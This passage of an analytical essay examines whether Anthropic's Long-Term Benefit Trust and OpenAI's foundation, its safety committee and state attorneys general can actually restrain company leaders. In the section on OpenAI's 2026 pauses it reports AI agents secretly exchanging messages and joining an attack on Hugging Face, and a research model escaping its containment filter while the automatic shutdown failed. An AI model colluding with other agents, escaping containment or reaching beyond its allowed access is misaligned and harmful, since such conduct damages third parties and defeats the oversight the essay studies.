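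Comparing when each employee signed with what they stood to gain from the tender offer would help to separate conviction from money and pressure. If new employees with no shares to sell signed as early as those with millions at stake, money mattered less than it appears. An anonymous poll from that weekend would be better evidence. On the wider question, the strongest evidence would be a mass refusal by employees that delayed a lucrative release and so lost them money. None of the OpenAI or Anthropic cases described here was of that kind.

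## Has Anthropic's trust kept its power as the company grew?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. Its designers promised it a majority in 2023, and it kept that majority when the company listed its shares in November 2026, as the design view predicted. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's registration document, reports that the listing also gave the seven co-founders control of nearly every other shareholder vote, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders and employees are therefore now better placed than outside investors to stop the trustees.

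### How the trust works

The LTBT is a *purpose trust*, which under Delaware law serves a stated purpose instead of holding property for particular people, who could sue if the trustees neglected them. Its purpose is the same as Anthropic's, to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Morley and colleagues, who drafted the trust, explain that the agreement gives the right to enforce it to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. They mention no such right for the public. If the trustees ignored a dangerous model, those able to sue would be the company selling it and investors hoping to profit from it.

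Anthropic created Class T stock at the end of a funding round in 2023 and gave all of it to the trust. The stock let the trustees elect one of five directors at first, then two, and finally three. Each step came after a set time or once the company had raised a set amount of money, and the trust had to reach its majority within four years. Anthropic said it went slowly because it wanted time to correct an experimental structure and because young companies often work best with few people to consult.

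Class T also gives the trustees advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post about the charter as it stood before the listing, gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to persuade the directors they elected to vote no, or to replace those directors, but it does not let the trustees veto the action themselves. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. On loops's account of the charter, it can do so only indirectly, through the directors it elects.

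Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviews. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, as OpenAI's old directors did, but Anthropic's trustees must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed. Morley and colleagues present the short term as a form of accountability, because the other trustees have to reconsider each appointment every year. It also means that a trustee who wants to challenge the company may need the others' votes to stay in office long enough to see the challenge through.

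The drafters provided three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a supermajority of shareholders could impose a change without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this third way a failsafe, and the supermajority it required grew as the trust gained power. Neither Anthropic nor Morley and colleagues gave the percentages in 2023.

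### Trustees and directors since 2023

| Date | Trustees | Directors elected by the trust |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Kanika Bahl, Paul Christiano, Jason Matheny, Zach Robinson and Neil Buddy Shah are the first five | |
| About May 2024 | | Jay Kreps joins |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins; Bahl and Robinson leave | Reed Hastings has joined by now |
| February 2026 | | The trust holds the right to elect four of seven |
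| April 2026 | | Vas Narasimhan joins |
| May 2026 | | Kreps resigns |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins; one place stays empty | Kreps's seat is still empty on 7 October |

By October 2026, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, was a trustee, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House, was a director. Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment did not say that the trust chose him, but loops infers that it did, because other shareholders had filled all the other seats.

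The trust received its board majority earlier than the 2023 timetable required, but it may have been late in electing its first director. Anthropic's earliest investment documents, from 2021, provided for a similar committee that would elect its first director in 2023. If Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent, was the first director the trust elected, he joined some months late.

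The trust has the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board, but its appointees have not always held a majority of the seats. Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined on 14 April 2026 and probably became the fourth sitting director chosen by the trust, after Kreps, Hastings and Liddell. Kreps left in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, loops writes. The trust's directors therefore outnumbered the others for less than seven weeks before falling back to three of six. The trustees left Kreps's seat empty for more than four months.

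Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the only original trustee still serving. The trustees' backgrounds have also changed. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI alignment. The four trustees in office at the listing came from global health, national security, central banking and astrophysics. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing with the US securities regulator, lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise intended for the trust. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems fair.

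Trustees like these may be good at judging people, and their main job is to choose directors. But if management told them a model was safe, they would need someone else to tell them whether to believe it. The board has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, lists its members as Narasimhan and Liddell. Both appear to be the trust's choices, though neither is a specialist in AI.

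Cuéllar's departure raises a different problem. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust after about seven months to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no suggestion that he did anything improper. But the case for the trust depends on trustees having no financial reason to please the company, and a trustee who might later work there has one. Requiring former trustees to wait a few years before taking a job at Anthropic would mostly solve this problem.

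### What one empty seat did to the trust's votes

After Kreps resigned, the board had six members. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan held trust seats. The other three were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred shareholders had elected. Under the charter, the chief executive could break a tied vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter.

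The table shows the outcome of a hypothetical board split and how a fourth trust director would have changed it. The split is hypothetical because loops describes only the rule, not an actual tied vote.

| Proposal | Trust's directors | Other directors | With the seat empty | With the seat filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release a profitable model | Against | For | Passes, because the chief executive breaks the tie | Fails, 4 to 3 |
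| Dismiss the chief executive | For | Against | Fails 3 to 3 if he votes; passes 3 to 2 if he stands aside | Passes, 4 to 3 or 4 to 2 |

With half the directors, the trust could not have stopped a release the chief executive wanted. It might have been able to dismiss him, but only if he did not vote on his own dismissal, and his sister's vote could also have been disputed as a conflict of interest. One more appointment would have given the trust enough votes to do either.

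The trustees could have made that appointment themselves, so the vacancy doesn't show that anyone took power away from them. They may have been looking for someone suitable, since a chief executive or investor with the right experience often has ties to a competitor or a customer. Still, the timing was poor, because the trust was short of both trustees and directors while the company was redesigning who would control it. In August, The Information reported that Anthropic was preparing extra votes for its founders, and from then until late October two of the five places on the trust were also empty.

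### The charge that the trust was powerless

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, first published in 2024 on the blog AI Lab Watch, is the best-known criticism of the trust. It pointed out that Anthropic relied on the trust to show that it would put safety ahead of profit but had not published the trust agreement. Shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, but nobody outside the company knew how many of them would have to agree. They would be unlikely to use this power if nearly all of them had to agree, but if a few large investors were enough, those investors could remove the trust whenever they objected to its decisions.

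The post made the narrow claim that someone who read the agreement might immediately conclude that the trust had no real power. It set aside the broader worry that the trust might lose a real conflict even with good rules, but it noted that the whole point of the trust is to act against people with enormous incentives, and that events at OpenAI had shown how far actual power can differ from power on paper. It added that even sincere drafters could easily write an agreement that left the trust too weak in practice.

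More than two years later, much of the narrow question was still open. Shortly before the listing, loops read the charter and found nothing in it that let other shareholders override the trust. One clause allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares, but only with the trust's consent. That was reassuring, but the failsafe that Anthropic had described in 2023 was presumably in the unpublished trust agreement. Morley and colleagues had written that the charter and the agreement used the same amendment procedures, so either the charter had changed since then or the procedures were in another document. loops also suspected that an unpublished voting agreement might require the trust to choose its directors in certain ways.

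Anthropic published the trust agreement on 26 October 2026, as one of 33 exhibits to the registration statement it filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists it next to the founders' agreement. So the complaint about secrecy was justified for three years, and Anthropic could have answered it at any time by publishing the agreement.

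The critics were partly right on the main point, since Mowshowitz's reading confirms that other people can overrule the trust. But the post's concern covered shareholders in general, including large investors, who have since lost influence. Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% after the listing (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), and both hold a class of stock with no vote on general matters. The trust also received the majority it was promised, which would have been less likely if it had no power.

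### What the listing changed

Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in a sale that closed on 20 November 2026. Zinner reports that the company estimates it will keep about $117 billion after costs, including proceeds from a separate sale to seven chip and cloud companies. Before the sale, Anthropic had asked its shareholders to approve a new share structure that would give the founders control of most votes, The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The company now has five classes of stock.

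| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public; the founders also own some | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
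| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The founders' 50.1% of the vote does not apply to the trust's four directors, and the trust has no vote on general matters, such as shareholder proposals. The founders' single share is enough to elect the other three directors even if every public shareholder opposes them. Before the listing, preferred shareholders chose one of those three, so outside investors have lost the only seat they could fill by themselves.

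The founders actually hold more than 50.1% of the vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of them also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei can also vote two charities' shares under irrevocable proxies. Issuing new stock doesn't dilute the Class F share, so the founders can give away most of their wealth, as they have pledged, without losing control.

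This power has two limits. The founders vote the Class F share together, so a majority of them must agree. If they can't, the share's votes follow the split among Class A shareholders, and the public then decides the matter. The share also disappears once the number of founders still at the company, out of the original seven, has been below three for 90 days. Anthropic's directors will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, so shareholders can replace only some of them in any year. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The trust's formal authority may be greatest long after the founders have left, when AI could be far more capable.

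The trust did not lose any seats, and its stock has no expiry date. But according to Zinner's summary of the final prospectus, somebody else must now also approve the person who fills one of its four seats. The trust has a majority of only one, so a single empty seat is enough to remove it, as happened in the summer of 2026. If the two sides could not agree on a candidate, the board would again be split three to three until they did.

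### Who can overrule the trust now

In 2023 Anthropic described the failsafe as a power of the shareholders. Suppose they still had that power after the listing, and using it required 75% of the general votes. Public shareholders hold at most 49.9% of those votes, so they couldn't use it without the founders. To use it themselves, the founders would need another 24.9 points, or about half of the Class A votes, some of which they already own. If the threshold were 85%, they would need about 70% of the Class A votes. These thresholds are only illustrations, but at any threshold above 49.9% the founders could block the removal of the trust's powers.

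Fried and Reiter had expected Anthropic to avoid a crisis like OpenAI's partly because a large majority of its shareholders could strip the trust of its powers. Investors who relied on that protection now need the founders' agreement to use it. The founders have thus protected the trust from investors but made it more dependent on themselves.

The more practical threat to the trust, which Mowshowitz identifies, is the founders and employees together. The founders' influence appears to come through the board's nominating committee, which can apparently refer some of the trust's decisions to a vote of the employees' Class E stock. The trustees must already notify this committee before they appoint a new trustee. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, is a member. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent of management, but exempts companies whose board a single holder controls.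 KSL points out that Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust. The trust's power over the board has therefore helped make Amodei's membership possible.

Employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor, according to Rijo. This is sensible, since a rival's staff shouldn't vote on who governs Anthropic. It also means a researcher who leaves for another laboratory in protest will have no say in a later dispute.

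A vote of this kind would give employees a formal version of the influence that OpenAI's staff had in 2023 when they threatened to leave. Supporters of the consent view should like this, because staff could express an opinion without endangering the company, and if the ballot were secret, nobody would have to sign a list that a returning chief executive might read. The vote could also help the trust. If employees sided with the trustees, the founders could not use it to overrule the trustees, and everyone would know that the staff were unlikely to walk out.

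The disadvantage is that employees risk little by voting. OpenAI's employees at least had to consider what would happen if they carried out their threat to quit, whereas Anthropic's could vote down a costly safety decision and keep their jobs. They own shares that such a decision would probably make less valuable, and they would hear the founders' side of the argument every day from their managers. The trustees, who work elsewhere, would be trying to persuade a large workforce they hardly know.

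### Replacing a chief executive who resists

Replacing a chief executive who refuses to leave is the hardest thing the trust might try to do. Suppose the trustees learn that the chief executive plans to release a model they believe is dangerous and will not delay it. The trust cannot order him to wait. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic's filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to go through the board.

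| Step | What it needs | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The trustees learn of the danger | Information from the company | Managers who withhold or delay it |
| The trustees decide to act | Probably three votes | Any two of the four current trustees |
| The trust's directors dismiss him | Four votes of seven | Any one of the four, by voting against |
| The trust replaces a director who refuses | A willing candidate, and for one seat an extra approval | Whoever gives that approval; perhaps the founders and employees together |
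| A successor takes over | Staff, suppliers and customers who stay | Any of these groups, by leaving |

The trustees' right to information has exceptions, such as protecting customers' secrets or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. An executive who wanted to delay the trustees could claim that an exception applied, and the company could start selling a model before the dispute was settled.

If the trustees did find out in time, they would still have to agree on what to do. The trust appoints new trustees by majority vote and presumably decides about directors the same way. With four trustees in office, three would have to agree, so the trust could act despite only one objection. The fifth seat was still empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Filling it would make a decision somewhat easier, because three votes would still be a majority and the trust could act despite two objections.

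The trustees would next talk to the four directors the trust has elected. These directors are not the trust's employees, and they owe duties to the shareholders as well as to the public. A director might think that the trustees were wrong about the model, or that dismissing a founder days before a release would do more harm than the release. If the trust has filled Kreps's old seat and the other three directors support the chief executive, all four would have to agree. Four directors also had to act together at OpenAI, but they had been discussing Altman's behaviour among themselves for weeks. At Anthropic, the concern would begin with trustees who were not at the board's meetings.

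The trust could remove a director who refused and elect someone else, which is the power that most clearly distinguishes it from an advisory committee. But this would take time, because the trustees would need a candidate willing to join the board of one of the world's most valuable companies in order to dismiss its chief executive. If the reluctant director held the seat that requires an extra approval, someone outside the trust could refuse the replacement. The founders might also try to have the employees overrule the change. A listed company must disclose a director's departure within days, so the chief executive would probably learn of the plan before the board could vote. OpenAI's directors kept their plan secret until the last few minutes, but Anthropic's trustees probably could not do the same unless all four directors agreed at the start.

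Dario Amodei would still have a say in Anthropic's affairs if he were voted out as chief executive. Altman lost his seat on OpenAI's board along with his job, but the trust could not take Amodei's seat, because it is one of the three that the founders' share controls. He would probably also keep his part in the Class F vote, unless the founders' agreement ends his membership when he leaves his job. The new chief executive would report to a board that included Amodei, probably also his sister, and a third director whom the founders could replace.

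Anthropic's board would then face the problem that defeated OpenAI's directors, the risk that staff would leave. It might be in a better position in one respect, because OpenAI's employees were waiting for a share sale that depended on Altman's return, whereas Anthropic has already raised its money. Zinner reports that its spending commitments for the year after September 2026 come to about $70.7 billion, against the roughly $117 billion it raised. Part of the money raised came from turning conditional promises by Google and the chip designer AMD into cash. Colson's fear that a shortage of capital would force the directors to give in is therefore less pressing than it was in 2024.

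Anthropic still faces financial pressure. It has roughly $900 billion in commitments spread over many years and needs rising sales to meet them. Google had another $10 billion of conditional financing available after the listing, and Rijo reports that Google can tie funding to Anthropic's revenue. If the board delayed a major model for six months, revenue would probably suffer, and Anthropic might lose some of that financing. The share price would also give employees and journalists a running estimate of the decision's cost. These pressures would build over months rather than days, giving both the directors and their opponents time to make their case.

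The trust could probably replace the chief executive if he had lost the confidence of the other founders or much of the staff. The founders and employees would then be unlikely to unite against it, and one of the founders might be a capable successor. The trust would probably fail if the founders and staff both supported him. Between these cases, the result would depend on how convincing the trustees' reasons were and whether their four directors had agreed to act before anyone else knew.

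### What an unused power shows

None of the accounts cited here reports that the trustees have publicly opposed Anthropic's management, over changes to its safety policy or anything else. Anthropic (2026) plans to publish a *Public Benefit Report* every year, and the first one ends with a commentary from the trust. If the company keeps this format, a trustee who disagreed with its policy could say so in the commentary, though Anthropic publishes the report.

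The trustees and the company could have disagreed on many subjects. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but will not slow the development of the most capable models unless the rest of the industry does too. A body whose purpose is the long-term benefit of humanity might support that policy, because a company that stopped alone would lose its influence over the others. It might also think the policy gives up too much. The trustees' view would be worth knowing either way.

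Three years without a public conflict is weak evidence about the trust's strength. The trustees may have agreed with management. They may have objected in private and won, which is how the trust's designers expected most disagreements to end, and in that case the trust would have influence that outsiders couldn't see. Or they may have expected to lose and kept quiet. If a strong trust had a 10% chance of a public confrontation in its first three years, and a weak one, whose members saw no point in trying, had a 2% chance, then someone who initially thought the trust equally likely to be strong or weak should lower the probability that it is strong only from 50% to about 48% after three quiet years. These figures are invented, but any pair of small chances would give a similar result.

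The founders' new share tested the trust's power better than most quiet years did, because Anthropic was rewriting its rules and could have asked shareholders to weaken the trust. The trust kept its majority, which counts in favour of the design view. But nobody was trying to stop the trustees from acting at the time. The founders may have kept the trust because they believe in it, or because it had never opposed them. Investors bought the shares knowing that they would have little say over either body.

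The trust's use of its ordinary powers is also easier to judge than its silence. It has elected several directors, and Anthropic seated them. Those directors now fill the safety committee and include Hastings as lead independent director. A purely decorative body would not have achieved this much. But the trustees took months to replace Kreps when his seat decided whether they had a majority, and one trustee left to join the company's management. Neither event suggests that the trustees were preparing for a conflict with the company.

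Some evidence could change this assessment without a crisis. The trustees could publish how often they have asked for information and whether the company has ever refused. Minutes or testimony might show that management delayed a release because the trust's directors insisted, and what the company lost by waiting. It would also help to know whether the trustees asked for anything in return when the founders took control of the general vote. A trustee's explanation for resigning over a decision would be informative too, especially if the remaining trustees then had to back either the company or their former colleague.

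## Does an outside enforcer change the result?

Anthropic and certain groups of its shareholders can sue to make the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust do their job, but the public can't. OpenAI's foundation is a charity, so the elected attorneys general of California and Delaware can sue its directors on the public's behalf. The attorneys general have already affected who controls OpenAI, but there is no public evidence that they or OpenAI's safety committee have overruled the company's managers about a model.

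### Who can sue a charity

Shareholders can sue a company's directors because the directors are managing the shareholders' investment. Nobody owns a charity in this sense, and the people it exists to help are often too numerous to act together. OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. If every beneficiary could sue, a charity could face constant lawsuits, so state law usually gives one official the job of suing on their behalf. Donors have given their money away, so they normally can't sue either, unless they kept some right over its use. Employees can sue over their own pay or dismissal, but not over the mission. A charity's directors usually can sue on its behalf, but Toner and McCauley gave up that right when they left the board.

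OpenAI deals with the attorneys general of two states because it incorporated in Delaware and operates in California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's charities, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets and checks that charities, including those from other states that do business in California, follow their founding documents.

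Outsiders can still ask these officials to act. In a petition that the San Francisco Foundation posted online, petitioners pointed Bonta to the 1990s, when nonprofit health providers were becoming for-profit companies. California regulators demanded that the full value of the charities' assets go to independent foundations. The petitioners wanted the same for OpenAI. That would have produced a very rich charity independent of the company but with no say over its models.

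### How the restructuring changed

Jennings began her review in October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert to a for-profit company. Under the plan OpenAI announced that December, a public benefit corporation would have run the business, while the charity held shares and paid for work in fields such as health and education. The charity would have lost control of the company.

In May 2025 OpenAI gave up that part of the plan and announced that the charity would stay in charge. The Delaware Department of Justice says Jennings and Bonta prompted the change. The department has an obvious interest in taking credit, but OpenAI also cited its discussions with the two offices. The company did not accept that the law had required the change. Ten days later, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta that it was complying fully with its legal obligations and that many of its critics' arguments "collapse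 under a fair account of the facts".

The two offices completed their reviews in late October 2025 and did not object to the revised plan. The plan kept the foundation in control but removed the cap on investors' profits. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) valued the foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal, but still contrary to the charity's mission.

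The attorneys general had therefore refused OpenAI something it badly wanted and, unlike the board in 2023, made their refusal last. Their advantage over the board was that OpenAI wanted to complete a particular legal transaction, and going ahead while two states were threatening to sue would have been very risky. A threat by employees to join Microsoft would not have removed that risk.

But the conditions did little to reduce the exit threat. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up some of its rights in the same deal but kept access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first.

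### What the attorneys general can enforce

Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation can appoint and remove the commercial company's directors only while it holds its Class N shares, which the foundation's board could give up. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create new shares that carry votes for directors.

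The Safety and Security Committee consists of foundation directors. It can require safety measures and halt a model's release even if the model passes the company's own risk tests. A contract between the foundation and the company must give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. On these matters, the commercial directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.

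The foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new company mission, weaker Class N shares or a headquarters outside California. During that time, Bonta can hire experts at the foundation's expense. He has no veto, so if they advise him that the change is harmful, he has to persuade the foundation or go to court. The memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but sets no fines. It does not let Bonta appoint a director, call a meeting of the committee or stop a model himself. He reserved all his other legal rights, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

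Some of these promises are much easier to enforce than others.

| Promise | What a court could check | What an official can mostly only ask about |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation controls the commercial board | Whether its shares still carry the votes | Whether it would ever dismiss a director |
| The safety committee can halt a release | Whether managers obeyed its order | Why it did not give one |
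| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | Records of directors weighing profits | What directors had in mind |
| A majority of commercial directors are independent | Whether they work for the company | Whether other ties affect them, since the board judges this itself |
| The company reports on its mission every year | Whether it published a report | Whether the report left out anything important |

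Not For Private Gain (2026) checked 20 conditions in September and found that OpenAI clearly met five. It could only presume that OpenAI met another eight, because no public evidence suggested otherwise. It thought OpenAI may have breached three, including the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. The group opposed the restructuring, so it was looking for failures, but the eight presumptions show how little the public can check. The attorneys general may know more from their private meetings with OpenAI.

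If the memorandum had been in force in November 2023, it would not have required 21 days' notice of the settlement that brought Altman back, because the duty does not cover replacing the charity's own directors or bringing back a chief executive. Delaware's broader condition, which requires OpenAI to tell Jennings in advance about significant changes in governance, might have covered the settlement, but neither official could have ordered the engineers to stay.

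An enforcer would help more if managers ignored an order from the committee. Bonta could ask a judge to make them obey, and they would have to consider the legal consequences as well as the commercial ones. If the committee gave way or never objected, he would have to prove that its members had failed in their duties, which is much harder than proving disobedience.

### The same people on both boards

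Until September 2026, the only foundation director without a seat on the commercial board was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the SSC. The other foundation directors could not have removed the whole commercial board without removing themselves. Only foundation directors sit on the SSC, so its other members must also have held commercial seats, and they could presumably outvote Kolter.

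David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, they run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, but the commercial company's chief compliance officer helps provide it.

The conditions gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only the foundation. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. Stokel-Walker reports that Christiano also attends the commercial board's meetings as a nonvoting observer, and Kolter has a similar right. The foundation therefore has two people who can hear what the commercial directors discuss without sharing responsibility for the company's profits, but they still need other directors' votes to dismiss anyone.

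Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was illusory because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooks the directors' dismissal of Altman, but that decision was reversed, so he has a point about control in practice. The foundation's shortage of staff weakens its control further. In September 2026 it had no chief executive and no publicly known staff to help the SSC supervise the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the commercial company "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, but the description is still odd because the foundation can halt any release.

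### Who decides whether to release a model

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its own policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group first assesses a new model and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker reports that Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The SSC can review that decision and require more safeguards or stop the release.

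Kolter testified in May 2026 that the SSC had formally requested a delay twice and had often caused other delays by asking for more information. This is the best evidence that the committee has a real effect, and Weissman could not have known about it in 2025. But Kolter also testified that the company had not pushed back. The managers may respect the committee, or it may have asked only for delays that they could easily accept. Outsiders cannot tell without knowing which models it delayed, for how long, and how much the company lost by waiting. The delays also do not show what would happen if Altman refused one.

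The SSC's review could also come too late, because a model can do damage before anyone proposes to release it. The memorandum lets the committee oversee development as well as deployment, and "mitigation measures" could include a pause in training. But OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out the committee's approval rights, or explained what it counts as a safety decision.

State law applies directly to some of these decisions. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it complies with California's AI transparency law and with a European code. Not For Private Gain explains that OpenAI faces penalties if it breaks this framework, but the framework covers less than the older Preparedness Framework. It applies largely to models that OpenAI deploys externally, and it omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the most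 dangerous level of capability. That commitment would matter most in an emergency, but it is one of the harder ones for an official to enforce because it remains in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as going beyond its legal requirements.

### Who ordered the pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. About 1,200 AI agents that were meant to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who handled a related failure in early July did not understand how serious this was and restarted the tests. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told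 the SSC.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. The pause applied to the latest models intended for release and covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by earning rewards for successful work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the attack and to early evidence that the company's forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Preparedness Framework's critical level for hacking ability. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August.

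The second pause followed an escape on 20 September. An internal research model found a gap in the filter meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and two and a half hours passed before someone stopped the run by hand. OpenAI suspended the training and testing of its most capable models and said it would resume once it had validated its fixes and finished more adversarial testing.

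During this pause OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about the model's behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

OpenAI presented both pauses as its own decisions. In its August announcement and its account of the Hugging Face attack, it did not say that the SSC or an attorney general had ordered either one. It did say that the committee would oversee the subsequent investigation into the attack, and the committee may also have asked for a pause in private. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), and the prospect of legal trouble could have influenced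 the managers. But OpenAI's executives most likely ordered the pauses themselves, following a public embarrassment and warnings from their own staff.

OpenAI said the new security work had come at great cost and delayed its research. It has also given more employees the power to interrupt a run. The safety, security and research teams must now pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, Fortune (2026) reports. But the executives could end the pauses once they were satisfied with the new safeguards. The episodes show that OpenAI can slow itself down when its leaders agree, but they don't show that the foundation could overrule those leaders and force a slowdown.

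### What the verdict in Musk's lawsuit left open

Musk, a donor, sued to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose without waiting for an attorney general to act. The suit failed in May 2026 solely because it was filed too late. The time limit depends on when the claimant knew, or should have known, enough to bring the case.

The verdict therefore does not show that the restructuring was lawful or that the old board was wrong about Altman. It also does not prevent the attorneys general from bringing their own cases. They represent the public rather than Musk, and California gives its attorney general ten years to file many suits over charitable assets.

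Musk was also an awkward representative of humanity because he owned a competing AI company. But his lawsuit produced testimony that the official supervisors had not made public. Without it, people outside OpenAI might still not know that the SSC had formally asked for two delays.

### Slow, underinformed and open to pressure

Sceptics can reply that public officials are badly suited to this work. Jennings took more than a year to review the restructuring. Bonta sued over the Hugging Face attack almost four months after OpenAI disclosed its role, and by then the company had paused training twice. The 2023 crisis lasted only five days. A judge can issue a temporary order quickly, but an attorney general first has to know what order to request.

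OpenAI had promised Bonta's office quarterly meetings and timely information about its operations. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) shows that he still had to serve a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, at the end of September. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI replied mainly with public information, its own blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. It also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but if they are roughly right, Bonta had not learned what he needed to know from almost a year of regular meetings.

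Other officials knew less about the attack. The main model was for internal research only, and OpenAI had never intended to release it, but the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" the experimental model behind the attack. The mistake matters because a rule about releases would not have prevented the attack.

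Both states also benefit from having OpenAI there. The California memorandum praises the company for creating thousands of jobs and includes a promise to keep its headquarters in the state. Delaware relies on company law for income, and its senator Chris Coons welcomed the deal partly because it reinforced the state's position in corporate governance (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). An attorney general might hesitate to drive away such an employer, especially if voters like its products.

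Political pressure can also push an official to act. In September 2025 Bonta said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman about children's safety (Bloomberg News, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025). On 16 November 2026 he sued both the foundation and the commercial company (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). He may have changed his mind because of the evidence, public alarm, or both.

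Bonta's complaint relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. These apply to ordinary businesses as well as charities, so he could use them against an AI developer with no foundation above it. He wants civil penalties and a court order to make OpenAI deal with the danger. If he wins an order that restricts how the company tests its models, an outsider will have stopped its managers from doing something they wanted to do, which the SSC is not known to have done. That would be good evidence for the public-law view, but weaker evidence about whether the 2025 conditions had strengthened OpenAI's own directors.

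## How similar bodies fared in other companies

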